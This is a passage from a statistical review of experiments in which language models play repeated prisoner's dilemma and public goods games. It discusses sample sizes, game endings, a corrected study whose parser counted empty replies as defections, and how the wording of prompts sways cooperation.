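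| 3 | 15% | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| 19 | 95% | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| 20 | 100% | 83.2% to 100% |

The confidence interval must be calculated from the number of games, because rounds in the same game are not independent. Using all 220 rounds (11 from each of 20 games) as the sample size would wrongly raise the lower limit for a perfect score to 98.3%.

The planner's 99.5% corresponds to 219 of 220 rounds, so mutual cooperation failed in one round of one game. If a success requires mutual cooperation in all 11 rounds, the planner succeeded in 19 of 20 games, and its true success rate could be as low as 75%. The 15% for predicting first corresponds to 33 rounds, but it is impossible to tell from the average alone whether these were three games of steady cooperation or rounds scattered across many games.

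Twenty games are enough when the difference is extreme. If one method succeeds in no games and another in all 20, there is a gap of 66 points between their confidence intervals. Twenty games are much less informative when two endings both give 20 successes, because the true rates could still differ by about 17 points. To show that a success rate is at least 95%, an experimenter needs 72 successes without a failure, and to show that it is at least 99%, 368.

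### Ten rounds or an 80% chance of another

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reported results for both endings in a public goods game. Four players received 20 tokens each per round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole received 1.6. Each player would end the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, or 20 if no one contributed.

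The players were copies of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. One prompt announced ten rounds. Another said the number of rounds was not fixed and the task would continue with probability 0.8 after each round. The instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens under the random ending, depending on the temperature. The ending made no difference to contributions by smaller models or by base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

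The fixed game lasted ten rounds and the random one five on average. After the first round, nine rounds remained in the fixed game and an expected four in the random one. The expected number of remaining rounds was the same in both games after round 6 and was higher in the random game only after that.

This mismatch does not explain the largest model's result. If a longer expected game encourages contributions, as it does among people, the mismatch would have raised contributions under the fixed ending at the start of the game. But it makes the size of the effect hard to interpret, because the ending's true effect could be larger than 1.8 to 3.3 tokens. A continuation probability of 0.9 would have made the expected length match the ten rounds.

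Teo gives no standard errors for this comparison and does not say how many groups played. The study's main experiment had 24 groups per condition. If the horizon test also had 24 per ending, and group averages had a standard deviation of 4 tokens, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.2. A gap of 1.8 tokens would then be weak evidence of an effect, and a gap of 3.3 fairly strong evidence. The agreement across temperatures is also some evidence. If the test covered all five temperatures of the main experiment and the ending had no effect, the random ending would have the higher average at all five with a probability of only 1 in 32.

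Another prompt had a hidden horizon, mentioning neither a number of rounds nor a probability. Its results could have shown whether announcing ten rounds lowers contributions or stating the probability raises them, but Teo does not report those results.

### A last round that changes nothing

A fixed ending also allows a test that needs no second condition. If players understand that no rounds follow the last one, they should contribute less in it than in earlier rounds. When Teo added "This is the final round" to the prompt, the largest model contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one.

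People in the experiment that supplied the human data began by contributing about half of their tokens and then gave about 0.9 fewer each round, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose slightly. Teo concludes that the largest model associates an open-ended game with cooperation but does not work out what the ending implies for each round.

The results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because a model that tends to contribute and is mildly influenced by the wording would behave the same way. The models are also small by 2026 standards. In Affonso's ten-round games, some commercial models cooperated in more than 54% of games in round 9 and 0% in round 10. People in comparable experiments typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

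### When the ending makes no difference

If a well-matched experiment finds the same cooperation rate under fixed and random endings, the players may be indifferent to the future. Some models in Affonso's study cooperated even in the last round and gave fairness and mutual benefit as their reasons. A player with those reasons does not need to consider how long the game will last. But Affonso points out that these models may instead not apply backward induction to cooperation, and his design cannot separate the two explanations.

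A model may also care about later rounds but fail to use the probability in the prompt. Mentioning the horizon does not prove that the model uses the probability. In the evolutionary tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, OpenAI's model cooperated in 508 of the 558 sampled moves where its rationale mentioned the horizon. An experimenter could ask the model how many more rounds it expects. A wrong answer would point to a problem with how the model handles the probability. If the answer is right but the model's play does not change, that would suggest the model does not act on what it expects.

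Testing more than two continuation probabilities also helps. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tested six values from 0.70 to 0.95 in a repeated trust game. For most models, the score per round peaked at about 0.925, where cooperation was also close to its highest. Above that value, a longer expected game helped some models and hurt others. An experiment with only two values, one on each side of the peak, could show no difference, and an average over several models could hide opposite effects.

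Sometimes theory gives little reason to expect a difference between fixed and random endings. With the payoffs that Zheng and colleagues used, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least 0.54. At 0.5, selfish players therefore cannot sustain steady mutual cooperation, although they could still sustain a pattern of taking turns cooperating. In other cases, a model cooperates too rarely or too often for an effect to show. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in at most 1.6% of moves in every condition, and Claude 3.5 already cooperated almost all the time under the random ending.

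Finally, the experiment may have had too few games. To show that two endings are equivalent, a researcher has to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example anything under 10 percentage points. The whole confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, must then lie within that range. If the standard deviation between games is 30 points and the true difference is zero, it takes about 155 games under each ending to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With 20 games under each ending, the interval would extend about 16 points in either direction, so the test could not show equivalence even if the two averages were identical.

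## A corrected study: a misreported horizon, missing answers and too few games per pair

Running more games does not fix a comparison if the records of those games are wrong. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) compared seven language models over 1,855 games, then audited their study and published a corrected version. In the first version, they had misdescribed how the games ended, and their program had recorded missing answers as moves.

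The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played every other model and a copy of itself, making 28 pairings, and each pairing played 10 to 18 games of each type. One type was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which the players could exchange messages before each round. The other types were a bluffing game, two word games and an auction.

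### An ending that the players knew nothing about

In the first version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun wrote that each prisoner's dilemma lasted a random number of rounds from 7 to 15 and that both players knew the maximum. With a known maximum, backward induction predicts defection in every round, so they compared the models' cooperation with a benchmark of zero.

In fact, every game ran for exactly 15 rounds, and the prompt contained nothing about the ending. The benchmark then no longer applies, because backward induction has no known last round to start from. Even a slight gap in the players' shared knowledge of the length matters. *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* (Neyman, 1999) proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium even if the players almost certainly know the exact number of rounds. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments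 without a commonly known end* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2012), one player received the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower. Both knew that the game would end, and each knew that the other knew it, yet mutual cooperation until the second-last round was an equilibrium, as was mutual defection.

Hiding the horizon does not provide a new benchmark to replace the old one, because the experimenter cannot control what players believe about the ending, as Dal Bó objected. One model may always expect at least an even chance of another round, while another may assume ten rounds, perhaps because many published games have ten. People seem to form such expectations from experience. In *The Shadow of the Past*, Leopold-Wildburger had teams play repeated prisoner's dilemmas without telling them the length or the continuation probability, and the teams apparently came to treat the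 game as finite. A language model that sees only the current game has to get its expectations from its training or the prompt.

The 15-round games can still show how often each model cooperates when it knows nothing about the ending. They also let us compare models, since all of them saw the same prompt, although one model may cooperate more only because it expects a longer game. They can't show whether a model uses backward induction, because only the experimenters knew that round 15 was the last. In the first version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun described Claude Haiku as the model with the strongest "end-game defection", but a late drop in cooperation could come from earlier moves or from a guess about the length.

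Hiding the ending can still prevent a drop in cooperation in the last rounds. In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, an early version of their study with people, Normann and Wallace (2004) found that cooperation dropped in the last three rounds when players knew that the game had 22 rounds. There was no comparable drop when players were told only that it had at least 22. Over the first 22 rounds, cooperation was 41.8% with the known ending and 51.1% with the unknown one. Each figure comes from ten pairs of players, and with the known ending, the number of cooperative moves per pair ranged from 1 to all 44. The 9-point difference has a standard error of about 16 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on average cooperation.

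### Empty replies that counted as defection

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a limit on reply length can cut them off before they reach the answer. The resulting score depends on the token limit and not on what the model can do, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, points out.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun allowed 1,024 tokens per reply. Kimi K2's hidden reasoning often used them all, and 78% of its replies in the prisoner's dilemma were empty. The parser, which reads the move from each reply, recorded every empty reply as a defection.

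As a result, Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% during the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first interpreted this as well-timed strategic defection, a finding they have since withdrawn. They have also withdrawn a finding based on λ, a parameter that measures how closely a player's choices follow the payoffs, with 0 meaning random choice. They had estimated λ at 1.10 for Kimi K2 and about zero for every other model, which seemed to suggest that strategic play in this game might require explicit reasoning.

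If Kimi K2 cooperated in every reply it completed, the share of empty replies must have risen from 23% to 95%. A likely reason is that the history in the prompt grew longer each round and the model reasoned about it at greater length. A constant token limit can therefore produce what looks like a change in strategy during the game.

The fault also distorted the average over all seven models. Recorded cooperation fell to 76%, but cooperation among valid replies stayed between 89% and 95%, so about 15% to 20% of the moves at that point must have been missing. In the first version, the recorded rate fell further, to 70% in rounds 9 and 10.

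Missing replies also lowered the opponents' ratings. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rated the models with chess's Elo system, in which every player starts at 1,500 and the winner of each game takes rating points from the loser. Two players who cooperate for all 15 rounds score 45 each and draw. If one player's last reply is missing and the parser records it as a defection, that player is credited with a 47 to 42 win.

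In the first version, Kimi K2 had a rating of 1,886 in the prisoner's dilemma, while the other six models averaged 1,417. GPT-4o mini, which cooperated in 99.5% of its moves, had the lowest rating, 1,320. If an opponent retaliated against a false defection, the retaliation counted as a real defection in the opponent's record. Removing Kimi K2's empty replies does not remove these retaliations, so the fault partly affected even the valid replies.

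The parser caused different errors in the other games. In the bluffing game, 99.5% of Kimi K2's replies and 86% of GPT-5 mini's were empty, and the default moves made both models look unusually honest. In one word game, two players win by choosing the same word. The parser sometimes entered the word "word" for a missing answer, and 62 games appeared to end in agreement on it.

### Errors that more games do not reduce

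Sampling error comes from having a limited number of games and shrinks as that number grows. Bias stays the same on average however many games there are. If a share e of replies is missing and a model cooperates in a share c of the others, a parser that records missing replies as defection gives an average cooperation rate of (1 − e)c, regardless of the number of games.

Suppose the true rate is 92% and 17% of replies are missing at random. The recorded rate is then 0.83 × 92% = 76% on average. If the standard deviation between games is 30 percentage points, more games have this effect:

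| Games | Standard error | Average 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 58% to 95% | 62% |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 63% to 90% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 70% to 82% | under 0.1% |

Playing more games narrows the interval around the wrong value. Kimi K2's λ likewise had a narrow 95% interval, from 1.00 to 1.20, although the estimate mostly reflected the parser's behavior. The model's lead of 320 rating points over the second-placed GPT-5 mini was more than seven standard errors, so no significance test would have given a reason to doubt it.

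### How many games one pair needs

Even with a sound parser, 10 to 18 games would have been too few to rank two models against each other. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated how many games it would take to detect a gap of 50 Elo points. Under the Elo system, a player who is rated Δ points higher should win a share

p = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

of games. For a 50-point gap they put this at 0.572, or 0.072 above an even match. (They used a straight-line approximation; the exact value is 0.5715.)

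They then applied Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the probability that the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, is more than ε away from the true average:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To keep this probability at 5% or less with ε = 0.072, n must satisfy 2 exp(−2n × 0.072²) ≤ 0.05. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives 2n × 0.005184 ≥ ln 40, which is 3.689. So n must be at least 3.689/0.010368 = 355.8, or 356 games per pair. With 10 games, the inequality guarantees only that the measured win rate is within 43 percentage points of the true one 95% of the time. With 18 games, the margin is 32 points.

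The usual power calculation gives a similar number. It compares one measured win rate with a known value of 0.5, and the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5²/0.072² = 378.

The similarity is a coincidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of games needed to measure a win rate to within 7.2 points, while the power calculation gives the number needed for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference when the true win rate is 0.572.

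Measuring to within 7.2 points is a weaker requirement. If the true win rate is 0.572, the measured rate will be below that in about half of all experiments, and an interval of 7.2 points on either side will then still include 0.5. On the other hand, Hoeffding's inequality is more cautious, since it holds exactly for any number of games and any results between 0 and 1, while the power calculation relies on the normal approximation. Each method can answer both questions:

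| Requirement | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate measured to within 7.2 points, 95% of the time | 356 | 186 |
| 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 0.572 | about 980 | about 378 |

The normal approximation is reasonable with hundreds of games, so an experimenter who wants to detect a 50-point gap should plan for about 378. Draws would lower this number. If half the games between two equal players are draws, worth half a win each, the variance is half as large, and about half as many games are enough. Hoeffding's bound does not change, because it does not use the variance.

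With 18 games per pair and no draws, an experiment can reliably detect a difference between two models only if the stronger model's true win rate is at least a little over 80%, a gap of roughly 250 Elo points.

### What pooling over opponents can rescue

In the first version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun argued that combining the 28 pairings made up for the small number of games in each. This is partly right, because a model's rating uses its games against all opponents. The row counts in the corrected tables imply 110 games for some models and 70 for others. With 70 games, the overall win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√70 = 6.0 percentage points, or about 41 Elo points for players of similar strength. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a similar median standard deviation, 40 points, by resampling games.

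This is still not enough to detect a 50-point gap. If two ratings each have a standard error of 40 points and the errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of 57. An observed gap must then be about 111 points to be significant, and the true gap must be about 158 points for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the first version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun stated that gaps above 50 points were reliably detectable, apparently because they compared the gap with the error of one rating. The ± figures in their rating table are labelled as 95% intervals but also seem to be standard deviations, since they have the same range (9 to 80) and median as the standard deviations.

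The total of 1,855 games also overstates the amount of data behind each rating, because it covers five types of game and each type has its own ratings. Seven of the 28 pairings match a model with a copy of itself, so those games can't show whether it is stronger than another model. Playing 356 games in each of the other 21 pairings would take 7,476 games for the prisoner's dilemma alone.

Pooling also changes the comparison from whether model A beats model B to which does better against this field of opponents. The Elo system assumes that a single number per player predicts every pairing. This is doubtful in the prisoner's dilemma, where an unconditional defector easily beats an unconditional cooperator but gains only a small lead over tit-for-tat. A model's average can therefore depend heavily on how many cooperators are in the field.

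Pooling also cannot remove the bias from the missing replies. Kimi K2 played all six other models, so pooling the pairings added its false defections to every model's record.

### Dropping the missing replies

Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected for the empty replies by leaving them out, which gave the range of 89% to 95%. This gives the right answer only if the missing moves would have resembled the others. They might not have, because a model probably reasons longest in difficult situations, such as after an unexpected defection.

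Suppose a model cooperates 95% of the time after its opponent cooperates, which happens in 80% of rounds. After a defection it would cooperate 20% of the time, but half of those replies hit the token limit. The true cooperation rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. Counting missing replies as defection, as the faulty parser did, gives 78%, which is closer to the true rate than the 87% obtained by dropping them.

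An experimenter can show how much such assumptions matter by calculating the cooperation rate twice, counting every missing move first as a defection and then as a cooperation. If the recorded rate is 76% and 17% of moves are missing, the two results are 76% and 93%. For Kimi K2, they would be 78 points apart, so the data are almost useless for estimating how often it would have cooperated. Both calculations also assume that the rest of the game would have been the same, but a real move in place of a default could have changed everything that followed.

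Researchers who test models on single questions treat missing answers in several ways. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) counts cut-off replies as failures to deliver an answer, not as reasoning errors. *ArgGYM* (2026) counts them as wrong, then repeats the comparison on the questions for which neither model was cut off. The equivalent of that second comparison for a repeated game would be to keep only games with no missing replies. But if 5% of replies are missing at random, only 21% of 15-round games between two models will have all 30 replies. If replies are not missing at random, the remaining games may be unusually peaceful.

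*Seeking in Space* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, leaves a model out of the ranking if more than 15% of its replies in a given setting are affected. By that standard, Kimi K2 would have had no rating in the prisoner's dilemma. A parser's rules can also change scores substantially when a model does reply. In the same test, Kimi-VL often left out a field that named its action, and accepting these replies anyway raised one of its scores from 6.5 to 33.1.

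It is better to prevent missing replies in the first place. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, points out that a low token limit saves no money on a model that finishes early, because providers charge only for the tokens generated. A short trial run for each model would reveal the problem. In *Same question, different history* (2026), one reasoning model completed only about 23% of its answers at first and about 95% after the researchers switched its reasoning off. In a study of strategic play, switching off the reasoning would change the player being tested, so raising the limit is the better remedy.

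### The records that made correction possible

Pechon-Elkins and Chun could not repeat the whole experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4o mini after they collected their data, so they had to rely on their saved records. They found from the game logs that every prisoner's dilemma had 15 rounds, and from the prompts that the players had not been told this number. The saved replies also let them distinguish an empty answer from a chosen defection, which look identical in a table of moves alone.

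The number of rows per model was another clue. One table in the first version used between 175 and 1,099 moves per model, although the complete records contained between 800 and 1,280. Kimi K2 had the fewest moves in the table. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew that table and recalculated the comparison from the complete records. They also published a list of the changes and deposited their data in a public archive.

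Han and colleagues saved less data, and their parser also counted unreadable replies as defection. They argue that this can only have lowered the cooperation rates they report. That is a fair defence of the finding that models cooperate, but not of comparisons between models that fail to answer at different rates. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, they had saved a record of every decision, which showed that the default was never used in 40,000 moves. For the other five models they had saved only the final moves, so they can say only that the default accounted for at most 2%.

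Saving the full prompt, the raw reply and the parsed move for every round would have been enough to find both of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's faults. Saving the stop reason, a label that many services return with each reply, also helps. The value "length" means the reply was cut off at the token limit, so a program can detect the problem during the first game and stop before playing the rest.

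## When the wording of the prompt matters more than the seed

An experimenter can use complete records to find faults in the games they ran, but not to learn what would have happened with a different prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues rewrote a short description of the player in three formats and measured how much cooperation changed. For some models, the format affected cooperation far more than chance differences between games did.

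### One persona in three formats

DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, at temperature 0.3. The prompt included the number of rounds. Each model played against a copy of itself and against four fixed opponents: tit-for-tat, a random player, always cooperate and always defect. Each condition had 30 games and used the same 30 seeds.

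The prompt included a persona, a short description of the player. It told the model to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play, adjust its strategy to gain an advantage and stay competitive. The three versions were formatted as plain prose, a bullet list and a two-column table.

With the prose persona, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves, so they must have cooperated in at least 82% of last-round moves. With the bullet list, they cooperated in 23.0% of moves, a fall of 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). The table shows the changes for all four models when each played a copy of itself.

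| Model | Prose to bullet list | Prose to table | Bullet list to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

The prose and the bullet list differ slightly in wording as well as format. The prose ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive". The list and the table are worded almost identically, so the 74-point gap between them is better evidence that layout alone affects GPT-5.2. Gemini played the same way with the list and the table but cooperated about 36 points more with the prose, so the difference in wording may explain its behavior.

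The parser retried an unreadable reply once and then recorded a defection. Ye and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so unreadable replies may account for part of the differences between formats.

Rewording the rules of the game also affected cooperation. Calling the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 percentage points compared with a standard description. Cooperation under the standard description was therefore at most 80.7%, although the same prose persona produced 98.2% in the persona experiment. The two experiments apparently described the game differently, so wording may also explain the gap of at least 17 points between their baselines.

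### Playing a copy instead of a fixed opponent

Switching from prose to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, ignoring direction, against the four fixed opponents and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Playing a copy also enlarged the effect for Claude, from 32 points to 78, and for Gemini, from 7 to 36, but reduced it for DeepSeek, from 10 to 1. Effects may grow in games between copies because both players can retaliate, so one defection can lead to many more.

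This pattern holds only for the comparison between prose and the bullet list. Changing the persona from prose to the table had a much smaller effect against a copy than against fixed opponents, both for GPT-5.2 (1 point versus 59) and for Claude (14 versus 43).

Payoffs in an earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), make the reason clearer. Against an opponent that always cooperates, a player who cooperates in a share c of rounds earns 5 − 2c points a round. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the prose, which is possible only if it cooperated in every round when given the prose and in none when given the table. With the bullet list it earned 1.46 points less than with the table, so it cooperated in 73% of rounds.

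| GPT-5.2's persona | Cooperation with an unconditional cooperator | Cooperation with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100% | 98.2% |
| Bullet list | 73% | 23.0% |
| Table | 0% | 97.0% |

When the prompt used the table, GPT-5.2 exploited an unconditional cooperator but cooperated with a copy of itself. The bullet list made it the least cooperative of the three against a copy, but not against the unconditional cooperator.

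The prompt also described the opponent differently in the two settings. In games between copies, it described the other player as a model with the same prompt framing. In games against fixed opponents, it described the opponent as following an unknown fixed policy. Some of the difference that Ye and colleagues attribute to interaction may come from this wording. Using the same description in both settings would separate the two causes.

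### The case against relying on one prompt

Ye and colleagues argue in the position paper that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. An exploratory study should at least show that its result does not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why models cooperate needs more checks, for example on the persona, how earlier rounds are presented and the rules of interaction. Policy advice needs the most checks.

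GPT-5.2 cooperated almost always when the persona was written in prose and mostly defected when it was written as a bullet list. A researcher who used only one of these formats could not have discovered the difference by playing more games with new seeds. The format also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate minus Gemini's was 74 points higher with the table than with the bullet list.

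Being able to choose among many prompts also makes it easier to find a desired result, even unintentionally. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) raises this concern about studies that use models to simulate human participants. Singh and colleagues chose their prompt because it gave consistent results, which is a milder case of the same problem.

One objection is that all empirical methods are sensitive to researchers' choices. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have developed standard ways to check for this sensitivity. In response to a second objection, about cost, they suggest testing the choices most likely to affect the claim and listing those left untested.

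Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested several language models on seven single-round economic tasks, describing each task in many ways without changing its payoffs. They fitted a behavioural model to choices made under some descriptions and used it to predict choices under another. Its predictions were often less accurate than those of a model fitted directly to choices under the new description, although the gap was smaller for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

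*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) found no effect from an alternative prompt template across 41 open models and six cooperation games. This suggests that not every rewording changes cooperation, though an average over so many models could hide opposite effects in individual ones.

Sensitivity tests also need replication. The 75-point fall was nearly the same in the May position paper, at 76 points. Both papers also simulated a social network of 100 agents, but the smaller effects there were not consistent. In May, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five significantly increased their tendency to interact with like-minded agents, but in October the difference was almost zero. Making agents active more often had no significant effect in May but a clear one in October.

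### What a shared seed can cancel

Using the same seeds in two conditions allows a paired comparison. The researcher subtracts the result of each game in one condition from the result of the game with the same seed in the other, then averages the differences.

Suppose results in both conditions have a standard deviation of σ between games, and the correlation between games with the same seed is ρ. The variance of one difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², so the variance of the average over n pairs is

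2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of games would. With no correlation, pairing gives the same variance as using separate seeds, and with a negative correlation it gives a larger variance.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the benefit of pairing in a simulated economy where the seed controlled all the random events. Across 22 seeds, correlations between results with and without a universal basic income ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired analysis showed a clear effect.

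In a repeated game, the moves of a random opponent can create such a correlation. Suppose that under each of two prompts, a model cooperates in the first round, then cooperates after 95% of its opponent's cooperative moves and 15% of the opponent's defections. In ten-round games against a random player, the model's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 15 points. About 65% of the variance comes from the opponent's moves, so using the same opponent moves under both prompts makes ρ about 0.65. With 30 games per prompt, this pairing reduces the standard error of the difference in cooperation rates from 3.9 to 2.3 points. Without pairing, the same precision would require 85 games per prompt.

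Tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect are deterministic, so a seed cannot create a correlation through their moves. In Ye and colleagues' games between copies, the program's only stated random choice was which player it queried first, and neither player could see the other's current move. Any correlation would therefore have to come from the models' replies. Hosted services do not guarantee that a seed will reproduce a reply, and a new prompt changes the probabilities of the possible moves anyway.

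The correlation was therefore probably close to zero in the games that produced the 75-point fall. Pairing does little harm in that case, because the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.05 with 30 pairs, compared with 2.00 for two separate groups of 30. Reporting the measured correlation would let readers see whether pairing had helped.

### Why 6 points can be significant when 14 are not

Ye and colleagues also varied how the prompt presented earlier rounds, using a table or a narrative, each with or without summary statistics. For GPT-5.2, switching from the plain table to the plain narrative lowered cooperation by 6.2 points (p < 0.001). For Gemini, the largest difference between two formats was 13.8 points, but it was not statistically significant. Both comparisons used 30 pairs of games.

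The results differ in significance because of the spread between games. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. If Ye and colleagues used this test, their p-values imply that the differences had a standard deviation of at most about 9 points for GPT-5.2 and at least about 27 for Gemini.

The formula for an 80% chance of detecting a gap is the same as for two separate groups, but without the factor of 2:

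n = 7.84 × SD²/gap²,

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences. Detecting a 6.2-point gap takes 17 pairs if the standard deviation is 9 points and 149 if it is 27. A researcher who planned both experiments from the expected gap alone could therefore use far too few games for Gemini. A small pilot with each model would give a rough estimate of the spread.

Gemini's result is not evidence that it ignores the format of the history, because the format's true effect on Gemini could easily be larger than its effect on GPT-5.2. However, the 13.8-point difference was the largest of several measured, and picking the largest tends to exaggerate the effect.

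The number of comparisons also affects significance. Comparing four formats in pairs takes six tests. If the format had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). Ye and colleagues used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first failure. This limits the chance of any false positive among the six tests to 5%.

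They applied the correction separately for each combination of model, kind of change and outcome (cooperation or payoff). With 24 such groups of tests, about one could still contain a false positive even if none of the changes had any effect. They did not correct the 48 intervals that compare play against copies with play against fixed opponents, and the position paper used no correction. The 75-point fall is more than 11 standard errors from zero, so none of this casts doubt on it.

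### Dividing 100 games between prompts

A researcher who wants to know how a model plays under prompts of a certain kind has to sample prompts as well as games. Suppose there are k prompts with m games each. Let τ be the standard deviation between the prompts' true cooperation rates and σ the standard deviation between games with the same prompt. The standard error of the overall average is

√(τ²/k + σ²/(km)).

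Running more games per prompt reduces only the second term. The table shows different ways to divide 100 games, assuming τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.3 (20 and 30 percentage points).

| Prompts | Games per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.2 points |
| 2 | 50 | 14.5 points |
| 5 | 20 | 9.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 7.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 3.6 points |

With one prompt, the standard error would be at least 20 points, however many games were played. The researcher would not see this, because the usual formula gives 30/√100 = 3 points for 100 games. A 95% interval calculated this way would contain the average over prompts only 23% of the time, or 7% with 1,000 games on the same prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same problem in simulations of ordinary model tests, where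 intervals that left out the choice of prompt became less reliable as the number of test items grew.

The assumed 20-point spread between prompts is realistic for some models. Across Ye and colleagues' three persona formats, the rate of cooperation between copies of the same model had a standard deviation of about 21 points for Gemini, over 40 for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and only 4 for DeepSeek. Three formats give very rough estimates, but using a single prompt would clearly have been much less risky for DeepSeek than for GPT-5.2.

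One game on each of 100 prompts gives the smallest error in the table, but writing and checking 100 prompts takes work. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of programming tests, gives a formula for the best number of runs per problem. With prompts in place of problems, it becomes

m = √(σ²c/τ²),

where c is the cost of preparing one prompt divided by the cost of one game. If a prompt costs as much as 40 games, the best number is between nine and ten games per prompt. Several games per prompt also make it possible to estimate τ and σ separately, which one game per prompt does not.

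Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where most of the variation comes from, which is not always the prompt. In a test of whether models' answers were safe, the choice of AI judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average, while the wording given to the judges accounted for less than 0.5%. In a multiple-choice test, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using a pilot to decide how to divide the same budget.

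The prompts must also describe the same task. "Exploit" may not be just another name for "defect", since it adds a moral judgement, so averaging over the two wordings may combine answers to different questions. Ten paraphrases by one author are also likely to be more alike than prompts from ten research groups, so the spread in their results would probably understate how much results could differ between studies.

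### When one prompt is enough

Some studies need only one prompt. For a company that will always run its negotiating agent with the same prompt, results for that prompt are more useful than an average over others. The standard error then doesn't include variation between prompts, and 100 games give a standard error of 3 points. Researchers should state whether they are estimating behaviour under one prompt or under similar prompts in general, as NIST advises for tests with a fixed set of questions.

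With one prompt, Ye and colleagues could claim that GPT-5.2, given the prose persona, cooperated in 98.2% of moves against a copy of itself in ten-round games at temperature 0.3. That is not enough evidence to conclude that GPT-5.2 is a cooperative model or that it generally cooperates more than Gemini.

A comparison within one prompt, such as one between a fixed and a random ending, can establish an effect for that prompt, but the effect may differ under another. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by different factors and found that, within every model, the resulting range of cooperation rates differed by a factor of about two between prompt languages. They limit their conclusions to the prompts as written and do not attribute the difference to language or culture. Repeating the main comparison with a few other prompts, even with fewer games each, would show whether a large effect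 persists when the prompt is reworded.
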